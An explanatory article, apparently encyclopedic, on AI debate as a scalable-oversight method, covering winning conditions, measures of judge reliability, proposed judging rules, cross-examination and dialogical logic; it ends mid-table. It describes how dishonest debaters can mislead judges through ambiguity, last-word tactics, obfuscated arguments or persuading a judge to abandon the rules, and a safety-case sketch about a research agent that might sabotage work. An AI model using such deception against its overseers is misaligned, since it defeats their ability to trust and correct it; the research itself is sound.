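# Winning conditions and the reliability of verdicts in AI debate

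## How an AI debate is judged and when a verdict is reliable

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict is used either as the answer to the question or as a reward to train the debaters. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to a system that knows more than its supervisor. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have found the mistake in an expert's answer will recognise it when a second expert, who has a strong incentive to look for it, points it out.

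A system in training tends towards whatever earns reward. In debate, winning earns reward, so what a debater learns depends heavily on the *winning condition*, the rule for what it must achieve for the judge to award it the win. The debater might have to convince the judge, refute its opponent, or back its claim with something the judge can check. It can do any one of these without doing the others.

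### The game

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the basic game in 2018. One round runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question, for instance whether a proposed plan is safe to carry out.
2. Each debater states an answer. They choose freely, and may both give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and each can attack what the other has said.
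4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss (the game is *zero-sum*), and training adjusts each debater to win more often. The two can be copies of one model playing against itself.

An AI debate is judged without looking up the correct answer. Honesty is supposed to be the better strategy because a lie has to withstand challenges from an opponent as clever as the liar. In an idealised mathematical version where both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far beyond what it could check alone.

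Irving, Christiano and Amodei offer a sample instruction that has the judge decide which debater said "the most useful true thing". Suppose the question is whether a certain program ever crashes. Alice answers yes, and argues that any program with a loop in it crashes sooner or later. Bob answers no, and produces a program with a loop that plainly never crashes. The program in question does crash, on an empty file, but neither debater mentions this. Alice's answer is true, and useful to anyone about to run the program. Bob's counterexample is also true, and it is the only sound argument in the debate. The instruction does not settle which of them wins. The judge also cannot apply it directly, because they need the debate to help them tell true statements from false ones. In practice, the judge goes by what the debate has led them to believe.

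The rest of the original proposal leaves the winning condition open and suggests rules that can conflict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei want a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, because that lets a short debate stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments. They want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also suggest that the judge could punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Under that last rule, Bob might well win the crash debate with the wrong answer. They note that how debaters behave near optimal play depends on how highly the judge values a better argument compared with pointing out a flaw.

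### What a verdict can be about

A verdict can be about whether the answer is correct, whether the reasoning behind it is sound, or which debater argued better. In the crash example, Alice's answer is correct, but her reasoning is unsound and Bob argued better.

In most experiments, the judge's official task is to pick the correct answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models defend opposing answers to a reading-comprehension question. The judge had to choose between the answers without seeing the story, and a debater won if the judge picked its side. The judge's decisions yield two statistics. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Khan and colleagues use it as a measure of persuasiveness, and they can compute it without knowing any of the right answers.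 Judge accuracy is the share of decisions that match the answer key. Only experiments can show whether accuracy rises when debaters get better at winning.

It is hard to keep other criteria out of an instruction to judge only the final answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the same model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges. Under the judge's prompt, Alice wins if her final answer is correct, and Bob wins otherwise. But Alice's prompt describes both her reasoning and her answer as critical to the decision, and the judge must mark her solution incorrect if she relies on an advanced theorem without proving it in full, even when her final answer is correct.

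Kenton and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge who has found an error in Alice's reasoning still doesn't know that her answer is wrong. To find out, the judge may have to solve the problem from scratch, which is much harder than confirming a local error. A large part of debate's appeal was that it would spare weak judges this work. Judging the reasoning instead would be easier, but it would reject correct answers that came with flawed proofs.

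One of their transcripts, from a run in which Alice had no opponent, shows the reverse case, where tidy-looking reasoning ends in a wrong answer. Over the course of a day, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders, and the judge retraced her steps and agreed. But she had assumed that letter 9 lands on the pile before the secretary types anything else. It may arrive later, between two of the older letters, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the older letters remain, letter 9 can come in any of *k* + 1 places or be gone already, and summing over all the possible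 piles gives 704. The judge checked the steps Alice wrote out but missed her assumption about letter 9, which she never argued for.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer, who offers a solution, and a critic, who may agree or disagree with it. The judge decides only whether the solution is correct, not who argued better, so both debaters can win or both can lose. This gives up the zero-sum structure that was meant to make the debaters oppose each other.

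### What to compare a debate with

A judge may reach the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the debate, so experimenters also test the judge without assistance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, have the judge model answer the questions directly. For reading tasks, the model answers once without the article, as a floor, and once with it, as an approximate ceiling. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a more detailed test, in which the judge picks the statement that seems correct before the debate begins and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Experimenters can then see whether the debate changed that judge's view, and in which direction.

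The other standard comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge may ask it questions. Khan and colleagues gave consultancy the same number of rounds as debate and the same cap of 900 words per transcript, so a consultant could spend 300 words on each argument and a debater 150. They ran each question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with the wrong one. A judge who believes every consultant would therefore score 50%.

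That makes consultancy easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge. They justify the even split as imitating a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They also tested *open consultancy*, where the consultant chooses its own side. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline, because comparing debate with a consultant assigned to defend an answer it would not endorse makes debate look better than it is. They also include a condition in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

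A variant called *double consultancy* isolates the value of refutation by giving the judge a case for each side, written by advocates who don't see each other's. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges did about as well this way as with debate. They concluded that either their debaters were not really refuting each other or the judge did not benefit from reading the refutations. This result makes it harder to justify awarding the win to the debater who refuted the other.

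### Measuring reliability

A *false acceptance* is a verdict for a wrong answer, and a *false rejection* is a verdict against a correct one. When two debaters defend two answers and exactly one is correct, every mistaken verdict is both errors at once, so accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right) is mostly enough to describe how reliable the judge is. When the judge rules on a single proposed answer, each mistaken verdict is only one of the two errors, and a judge can make many of one kind and few of the other.

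Kenton and colleagues (2026) summarise such a judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Write *TP* for the correct answers that the judge accepts, *TN* for the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* for false acceptances and *FN* for false rejections. Let *C* and *W* be the total numbers of correct and wrong answers, and *A* and *R* the total numbers that the judge accepts and rejects. Then

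$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{C \times W \times A \times R}}$$

The value is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if the verdicts carry no information about the answers. They chose this measure because it uses all four counts, and because an uneven mix of correct and wrong answers distorts it less than it distorts accuracy.

*Less* still means *to some degree*, as an invented example shows. A lenient judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A strict judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Each judges two sets of 1,000 answers, one with 500 correct and the other with 900 correct.

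| Answers | Judge | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 correct, 500 wrong | Lenient | 200 | 50 | 75% | 0.52 |
| 500 correct, 500 wrong | Strict | 50 | 150 | 80% | 0.61 |
| 900 correct, 100 wrong | Lenient | 40 | 90 | 87% | 0.42 |
| 900 correct, 100 wrong | Strict | 10 | 270 | 72% | 0.38 |

Each judge has the same error rates in both halves of the table, but the strict judge makes fewer errors on the even mix and the lenient judge makes fewer when 900 answers are correct. On the even mix, switching from the lenient judge to the strict one prevents 150 false acceptances and adds 100 false rejections. On the 900-to-100 mix, it prevents 30 and adds 180. If both errors are equally bad, the strict judge is better as long as fewer than 60% of the answers are correct. If they are not, the strict judge is better on the even mix whenever a false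 acceptance is more than two thirds as bad as a false rejection, but on the 900-to-100 mix only when it is more than six times as bad.

Accuracy can also reward a judge whose verdicts carry no information. A judge who accepts every answer scores 90% on the second mix, better than either judge in the table. Because judges in consultancy tend to agree with whoever is talking, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. On the counts above, the strict judge has the higher macro-F1 on the even mix (0.80 against 0.74), but the lenient judge still does better on the second (0.70 against 0.60).

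The choice between the judges also depends on how their verdicts are used. On the second mix, about 5% of the answers that the lenient judge accepts are wrong, against under 2% for the strict judge, so someone who acts only on accepted answers might still prefer the strict judge. But three quarters of the answers that the strict judge rejects are correct. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm in training, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. That seems right when the proposer is the only one rewarded. In a zero-sum debate, it understates the harm of false rejections, because Bob gains whatever Alice loses and is therefore rewarded for attacking a correct answer.

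Judges who state their confidence can also be tested on whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that their verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a judge who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Calibration lets a supervisor discard doubtful verdicts. When Khan and colleagues dropped the human verdicts below 75% confidence in one form of debate, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. But calibration alone is not enough, because a judge who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated when half the answers are correct, yet doesn't help identify them.

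### What depends on a reliable verdict

The clearest account of what depends on a judge's reliability comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Irving and colleagues, 2025) outlines a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results.

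In the sketch, the developer trains the agent through debate and then has to defend four claims. The first is that training has brought the debaters close to optimal play. The second is that, close to optimal play, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The third is that further training during use keeps that fraction below a limit, ε. The fourth is that an agent with an error rate of ε cannot do unacceptable damage, because effective sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent is likely to complete before the developer resets its isolated data centre.

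The claim about wrong answers depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues assume "good human input", meaning that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, must "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers" over the questions that judges actually face. In the recursive kind of debate they have in mind, those questions are small, because the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement and the judge decides only the last piece of it. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so verdicts must track correctness. They may not do so even when the last piece looks sound. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could use one term in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that every part passes inspection even though the whole is false.

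They expect random errors by the judge to average out over the course of training and worry only about systematic ones. Even the invented lenient judge accepts correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones, so if its mistakes are random, honest answers still earn more reward on average. But if the 40% of wrong answers it accepts are all of one kind, such as those in a confident tone, a debater in training can learn to produce that kind every time, and the rate of false acceptance climbs from 40% towards 100%. Accuracy, MCC and the other measures above, taken once on a fixed set of answers, are the same whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic.

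Buhl and colleagues propose using trial debates to gather evidence on human error. In fields with known answers, such as mathematics, researchers can check the verdicts directly, but the results may not carry over to other fields. In those fields, they can test judges for known biases but not for unknown ones. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

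## Rules for crediting claims that the judge cannot check

Researchers want to use debate for questions whose full justification is too long for any judge to read, so the judge always has to decide how to treat claims they can't verify. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) tries out several rules on a toy problem. Two debaters have to give the total of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers.

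The debaters can make this work by splitting the list. Suppose the numbers are 12, 15, 9, 14, 8, 13, 11 and 9, which add up to 91. A debater who says 91 can say that the first four numbers come to 50 and the last four to 41, and the judge can confirm that 50 + 41 = 91. A debater who says 92 has to give a wrong total for at least one half, for instance by claiming 50 and 42. The opponent disputes the 42, so the liar splits it into 21 for the first pair and 21 for the second. The second pair is 11 and 9, and the judge can see that they add up to 20. Two splits are enough to expose a lie about eight numbers, and nine are enough for 1,024.

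This happens only if the rule for winning rewards debaters for splitting totals and disputing the right half. Demski wants honest play to be an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing its own strategy. He also wants the rule to give useful feedback long before the debaters reach that point, and to be one that a real person would plausibly follow, whether the debaters are terrible or very good.

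### Honest belief, the last word and the first lie

The most natural rule is for the judge to pick whichever answer seems more likely after the debate. It rewards a debater for changing the judge's mind. Demski thinks it would be ideal if it worked.

Early in training, the debaters are incompetent, so the judge has no reason to believe either the one who says that the first half comes to 50 or the opponent who denies it. Splitting the list therefore brings no reward, and the debaters don't learn to do it. Catching the opponent in a lie brings little reward either, because both sides say false things all the time and one more falsehood is weak evidence about the total. Demski compares this to school debating. If judges in school debates voted for the side they agreed with, they would mostly vote for what they already believed, and good arguments would go unrewarded.

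Better debaters create a different problem if they answer in turn and the first takes the true answer, leaving the second to defend a false one. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater and discount everything the second says. The judge may even treat a proven lie by the first as a slip that doesn't affect the answer, so nothing keeps the first debater honest. A distrustful judge does no better, with only unverified subtotals and a few two-number sums to go on. Demski accepts that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he would want to see the argument for that.

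Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended honest judging in the comments. She would address the weak early feedback by training the debaters on human debates first, or by giving them so much other data about people that they could predict the judge's ruling as they would any other human behaviour. She also suggested a finer score, in which the judge assigns a probability to each answer and each debater's score is the probability of its own answer minus that of its opponent's. This helps most at the start, but less with a judge who already expects the first debater to be right.

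In school debating, a claim stands unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes that. Debaters learn to answer everything, and the judge needs no opinion about the subject. But Demski calls this "a terrible rule" because it rewards whoever gets the last word. A debater could claim in its final statement that the last four numbers add up to 42, and nobody would have a turn left to object. He later suggested ending debates at random, so that no debater can save an indefensible claim for a turn it knows is the last. Random endings wouldn't stop a debater from making more claims than its opponent has room to answer. In American policy debate, many speakers read at around 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes this as an accepted human way of gaming the rules.

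Under Demski's remaining candidate rule, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. If neither is caught, the judge decides according to what they honestly believe. This gives each debater a reason to stay honest for longer than its opponent. Demski got the idea from a holiday example that OpenAI used to introduce debate. Alice recommends Alaska, Bob says Bali is better, and Alice replies that Bob's client won't get a passport in time for Bali. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) says that if Alice had instead switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

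A debater also has a reason to say as little as possible. In Demski's example, one debater says the list adds up to 92 and refuses to explain. The other says 91, which is correct for the invented list above, and gives 50 and 41 as the totals of the two halves. The first calls this a lie without saying which part is false. The judge can't add up either half, so it can't catch either debater in a falsehood. It has only its honest belief to go by, and it leans towards the debater who spoke first. The debater who said 91 gave its opponent two extra claims to attack and gained nothing by doing so.

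### Trusting what nobody disputes

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of AI debate, answered Demski with a rule that depends on how many steps of the debate remain. If no steps remain, the judge makes their best guess. If *N* + 1 steps remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes each debater could have defended each of its statements in a further debate of length *N*.

The rule builds up trust one level at a time. With one step left, the judge can accept the total of a pair they haven't added, because a challenge would have shown them that pair. With two steps left, they can accept the total of four numbers, because a challenge would have led to a one-step debate, which they already know how to judge. Each further step doubles the length of the list whose total the judge can accept without checking. The debater who says 92 can no longer win by keeping quiet. Its opponent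 has committed to 50 and 41, and if the first debater disputes neither, the judge accepts both and the total is 91. Christiano expects a debater who justifies its claim to beat one who neither justifies its own claim nor challenges its opponent's.

Demski pointed out that this covers only what happens when nobody objects. For cases where someone does, Christiano referred him to the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019. Under those rules, if the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they start a new debate about it, one step shorter, and the judge decides the whole contest on that debate. A revised version would have sent them back to the original question afterwards and penalised whoever had made the untenable claim.

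This only works if debaters dispute false claims when they see them, and Christiano accepts that they don't at the start of training. A debater that picks out the false half 80% of the time at each split reaches the false pair after nine splits only 13% of the time. At 99% per split, it gets there 91% of the time. Even at the end of training, Christiano says, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much by a challenge. Two incompatible answers may both survive a debate of length *N*, and he calls what the judge should infer from this "basically the open research question". A debater may also have let a claim pass because the flaw was too hard to find, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

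Demski also worried that debaters could argue in circles too large for a debate to expose. Christiano replied that a judge with no steps left should accept "X because of Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge's uncertainty about Y and Z carries over to X, so a circular argument gains little.

But the judge also has to make sure that the debate examines the right argument. Demski gave an example in the comments on his later essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. One debater argues that 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other argues that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and the answer must be one less. The honest debater asks which step of the argument for 4 is wrong. The opponent says that it doesn't know, but that the argument for 5 shows one of them must be, and asks the same question back. If the next round examines the false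 argument, the dishonest debater can defend 2 + 3 = 6 with another step of the same kind, and keep doing this until time runs out. Rohin Shah, who was arguing the other side, suggested examining both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take about twice as much work.

Christiano didn't think any of this was limiting debate in practice. OpenAI's judges were simply told to assume that both answers were reasonable, and the more helpful debater usually won.

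### Who answers first

If the debater who answers first usually has the true answer, the judge can learn to rely on the speaking order instead of the arguments. Demski's alternative was to have both debaters answer at once. But they are usually copies of one network, so they will tend to choose the same answer and leave the judge with no disagreement to decide.

Shah thought that standard machine-learning techniques would solve this. Trainers could discard rounds with matching answers and draw new ones, or reward variety early on and phase the reward out. Demski himself suggested keeping the order but hiding it from the judge. He noticed, though, that debaters might argue about who went first and might cite each other's internal activations as evidence. Vojtech Kovarik proposed letting the second debater agree with the first for a draw, which could make honest play more stable but would teach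 the debaters little.

Kosoy proposed asking yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side in advance. The judge then has no idea which side is more likely to be right, and Demski agreed that this largely met his objection. Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement in the experiments described earlier. But many questions that look like yes-or-no questions have answers such as "it depends" or "both are wrong". And since one debater has to defend a wrong answer, the debaters can no longer both be honest. Researchers can only hope that the debate will usually expose false claims if it lasts long enough.

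Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the shared question. Each debater would defend an unrelated claim and attack the other's, and the judge would decide which debater had the better combined defence and attack. This prevents the debaters from giving the same answer and makes it explicit that the judge is comparing the quality of arguments. A user would get an answer by asking the system to defend a claim like "you will convince me that the best answer to my question is the first one you mention".

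### Cross-examination

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments at OpenAI in which people played the debaters and argued over short but tricky physics problems. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, but in free-form debates even clever judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking questions of their own.

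So the team made the debaters narrow their disagreement round by round. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other side's claims. Each side then concedes or contests the objections to its own argument, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one. The judge decides the final round, and its winner wins the debate.

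This made ambiguity much more useful to a liar. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and implies Y. X has one meaning on which it is true but doesn't imply Y, and another on which it implies Y but is false. The debater can use the first meaning when the opponent disputes X and the second when the opponent disputes the inference. In one debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the tub overflows. That argument requires "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice with its air in another. The judge can't just penalise vague statements, because an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar idea will be vague too.

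*Cross-examination* lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment when the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the current dispute. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The argument narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are four, and the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, by adding the primes up to 5 to those between 5 and 10. Before objecting, the honest debater asks the copy whether "between" includes 5. If the copy says no, only 7 fits, and the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes in that range. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks the addition.

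A debater may put the same question to about ten copies of its opponent and show the judge whichever answer it likes, which makes inconsistency risky. If the copies give an incriminating answer only one time in five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one. Honest but careless debaters are also at risk. If one misspeaks 5% of the time, its opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote.

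Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers proposed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who suspects that an answer has changed can send the debate back to the earlier round and replay it from there, provided both sides act in good faith. The second, which they hadn't tested, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room, and the remaining two, A and B, debate. If A suspects that B has changed an answer, B's partner comes back, reads only what was said up to the disputed claim, and answers the same question. A's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from B's partner. If the guess is right, A's team wins.

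Commenters soon found ways to exploit the team version:

- A guess between two answers is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge, whether or not it suspects anything.
- A's partner gets to read the whole debate, so a debater caught between two conflicting answers can issue a challenge just to let their partner see which one to give.
- If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team can make it early so that the honest team can't.

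One commenter suggested a simpler test, in which the challenger asks a yes-or-no question and wins if B and B's partner disagree. But the challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest people would probably disagree. Another commenter noticed that B's team could protect itself by always answering yes. Randomly reversing the question would help, as long as the debaters couldn't tell whether it had been reversed.

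Using real copies of an AI system avoids these loopholes but creates other problems. The honest debater has to predict what the copies will say, and a commenter doubted that being identical would be enough, because each debater might focus on its own case. Christiano replied that both debaters could run on one shared model, so that they share its internal workings as well as its weights. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium. A debater under cross-examination does best by agreeing with its other copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret.

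### When it pays to concede

OpenAI's rules also told the judge that if the debaters conceded every objection, it should assume each one was more likely than not to be valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time. The honest debater will contest the objection only if that gives better odds than conceding, so it may concede a bad objection that does no harm.

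In a zero-sum debate, a losing debater has nothing to lose by continuing to argue. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring system that would make the losing debater stop. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns to reply. The judge evaluates each reply as if nothing will refute it. If a reply seems to defeat the previous statement, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gains nothing. The scores add up over the debate, which may end at random after any turn.

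In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with $100. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work. The judge is convinced, so the second debater gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first gains 1 and the second loses 2. The second debater then concedes, and both finish on −1.

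Whether a reply is worth making depends on what the opponent is likely to do next. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts the reply, *r* the chance that the opponent then refutes it if the debate continues, and *p* the chance that the debate ends first. Looking one exchange ahead, the reply is worth

$$a - 2(1-p)\,r$$

points on average, and conceding is worth 0. Earlier losses don't enter into it, so a debater who has already lied has no extra reason to keep lying. The table uses invented probabilities, with a 10% chance that the debate ends after each turn. The last column shows what would happen if a defeat cost 1 point instead of 2.

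| Reply | *a* | *r* | Value if a defeat costs 2 | Value if a defeat costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie against a true claim | 95% | 100% | −0.85 | +0.05 |
| The truth against a lie, when further lies are hard to find | 90% | 20% | +0.54 | +0.72 |
| The truth against a lie, when further lies are easy to find | 90% | 60% | −0.18 | +0.36 |

If a defeated debater loses 1 point, the liar should carry on even when the opponent is certain to refute it if given the chance, because the debate might end first. Demski therefore set the penalty at 2 points. But in the bottom row, this larger penalty makes conceding the better choice for an honest debater who could expose the lie nine times out of ten, because the liar is too likely to come up with a convincing answer. The larger penalty also fails to deter lying if debates are too short. When a debate is at least as likely to end as to continue,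 a lie that is sure to convince the judge never loses points on average, even if a refutation is certain to follow.

Kovarik had argued that debate should stay zero-sum. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if confusion makes both sides lose. Demski's scoring has no such penalty for confusion, but it can also reward silence. If both debaters can always find a convincing reply, each gains 1 point by costing the other 2, so both score higher when neither challenges the other. Demski thought that training could prevent this by rewarding each statement only for the judge's reaction and the opponent's next reply, so that the debaters never learn to maintain a truce.

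Shah doubted that the scoring solved anything. If every statement, true or false, has some convincing reply, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest from dishonest play, so no scoring system can favour honesty. If some true statements have no convincing reply, the honest debater eventually makes such a statement, and an ordinary zero-sum debate works if it lasts long enough for that to happen. Demski largely conceded, adding a note to the essay that he hadn't offered much of an argument for his scoring and writing in the comments that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for it to help. He still thought it plausible that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find than the truth, in which case training might settle on honesty anyway.

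His proposal still has one advantage. Because both debaters can be honest, a developer with some way of detecting deliberate lies could punish lies by either debater. In a debate with assigned sides, the same punishment would fall on whichever debater had to defend the wrong answer.

### Whether the judge will follow the rule

All these rules assume that the judge applies them. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that a sufficiently capable debater could persuade a human judge not to. Suppose the question is what 2 + 2 equals, and Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences may well choose Bob. Debaters who know this will stop answering the question whenever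 they have something more valuable to say, and very capable debaters nearly always will have something more valuable to say.

A commenter objected that the judge could use Bob's plan and still give Alice the win. Collman doubts this because the verdict also trains the debaters, so a win for Bob makes more such plans likely. For the same reason, using the judge's decision only as training feedback and discarding the winning answer wouldn't help. Collman considers choosing a judge who always follows rules, but thinks a good enough argument could change that judge's mind too. He also considers adding a third agent to defend the rules. But if a persuasive case for following them existed, the debaters would have foreseen it and answered the question to begin with.

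Collman thinks limiting the answers to yes or no, or to a short list, would work in practice, but this rules out the answer that the question rests on a mistake. He is more than 99% confident that the problem exists for optimal play before a judge who cares about consequences, and about 70% confident that there is no trivial fix and that nobody can safely ignore it. The problem doesn't affect experiments with two fixed answers, and it arises only if the debaters know something worth more to the judge than the answer the judge asked for.

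### Letting a trained judge find the norms

In 2023, a group at Anthropic and New York University stopped trying to specify the rule. Their debates have two assigned answers and no required structure. The judge practises on questions with known answers and finds out each time whether the verdict was right, while the debaters learn to persuade that judge. The group hoped that useful norms would emerge. For example, if debaters who refuse to justify their totals are usually wrong, a judge with enough practice should come to distrust them without being told to.

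In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this work, Samuel Bowman (2023) explains that the debaters earn reward according to the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. If one debater argues better and answers every objection but doesn't give a complete case for its answer, the judge should stay at 50–50, and neither side gains. Bowman accepts that many debates will end this way, as long as the judge is right when they do reach a verdict.

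*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports an early test with versions of the language model Claude 2. The debaters argued over stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer, or the logarithm of the odds. The reward is 0 when the judge is 50% sure of the debater's answer, about 1.1 at 75%, and about 4.6 at 99%. A debater can therefore keep increasing its reward by making an already convinced judge more certain.

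Over 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about reading debates. In an earlier run where only the debaters were trained, they learned to persuade the judge by granting that the right answer looked correct at first glance and then claiming that a closer look favoured the wrong one. Training the judge alongside the debaters removed this problem.

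This is encouraging, but it tests little of the plan. For simplicity, the team made the judge choose an answer every time, so no debate could end undecided. Each debater also wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The judge could not learn how much weight to give an unanswered challenge or a concession, which is what Demski and Christiano were arguing about.

Bowman says that in a related study with human debaters and judges, the judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions after months of training. He hopes that people can unlearn any fallacy if someone points it out often enough, and says that "none of this works" if they can't.

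Bowman's standard also leaves unanswered some of the questions that the original proposal was meant to answer. He says his approach fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge to follow. A judge who insists on a complete case would leave the total of 1,024 numbers undecided unless the debaters went through all 1,023 additions. Christiano's judge could decide after nine splits of the list, but would accept a false total if the opponent missed the mistake.

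## Classical and constructive dialogue games

In all the protocols described so far, a judge has to weigh the arguments. Logicians have designed debates that need no such judge, because a player who runs out of legal moves loses. The German mathematician and philosopher Paul Lorenzen proposed them in 1958 and developed them with his student Kuno Lorenz. A *proponent* asserts a thesis, an *opponent* challenges it, and they take turns challenging and answering each other. If the proponent may go back and answer an old challenge differently, the proponent can force a win exactly when the thesis is a theorem of classical logic. Without that option, the proponent can do so exactly when it is a theorem of constructive logic.

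Classical logic treats every statement as either true or false, even when nobody can tell which. This lets us prove that something exists without finding it. For example, there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which $a^b$ is rational. If $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ is rational, then *a* = *b* = √2 works. If it is irrational, then $a = \sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ and *b* = √2 works, because $a^b$ is then 2. We can't tell from this argument which pair works. The argument isn't valid in constructive logic, often called intuitionistic logic, although other proofs of the same fact do name a pair. A constructive proof of "A or B" has to prove A or prove B, and a constructive proof that something exists has to produce it.

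### What a player has to defend

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives one rule for each of the six logical words. The rules are the same for both players and in both the classical and constructive versions of the game.

| Statement | Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The challenger picks A or B and asks for it | The speaker asserts the part that the challenger picked |
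| A or B | The challenger asks which | The speaker picks A or B and asserts it |
| If A, then B | The challenger asserts A | The speaker asserts B |
| Not A | The challenger asserts A | None |
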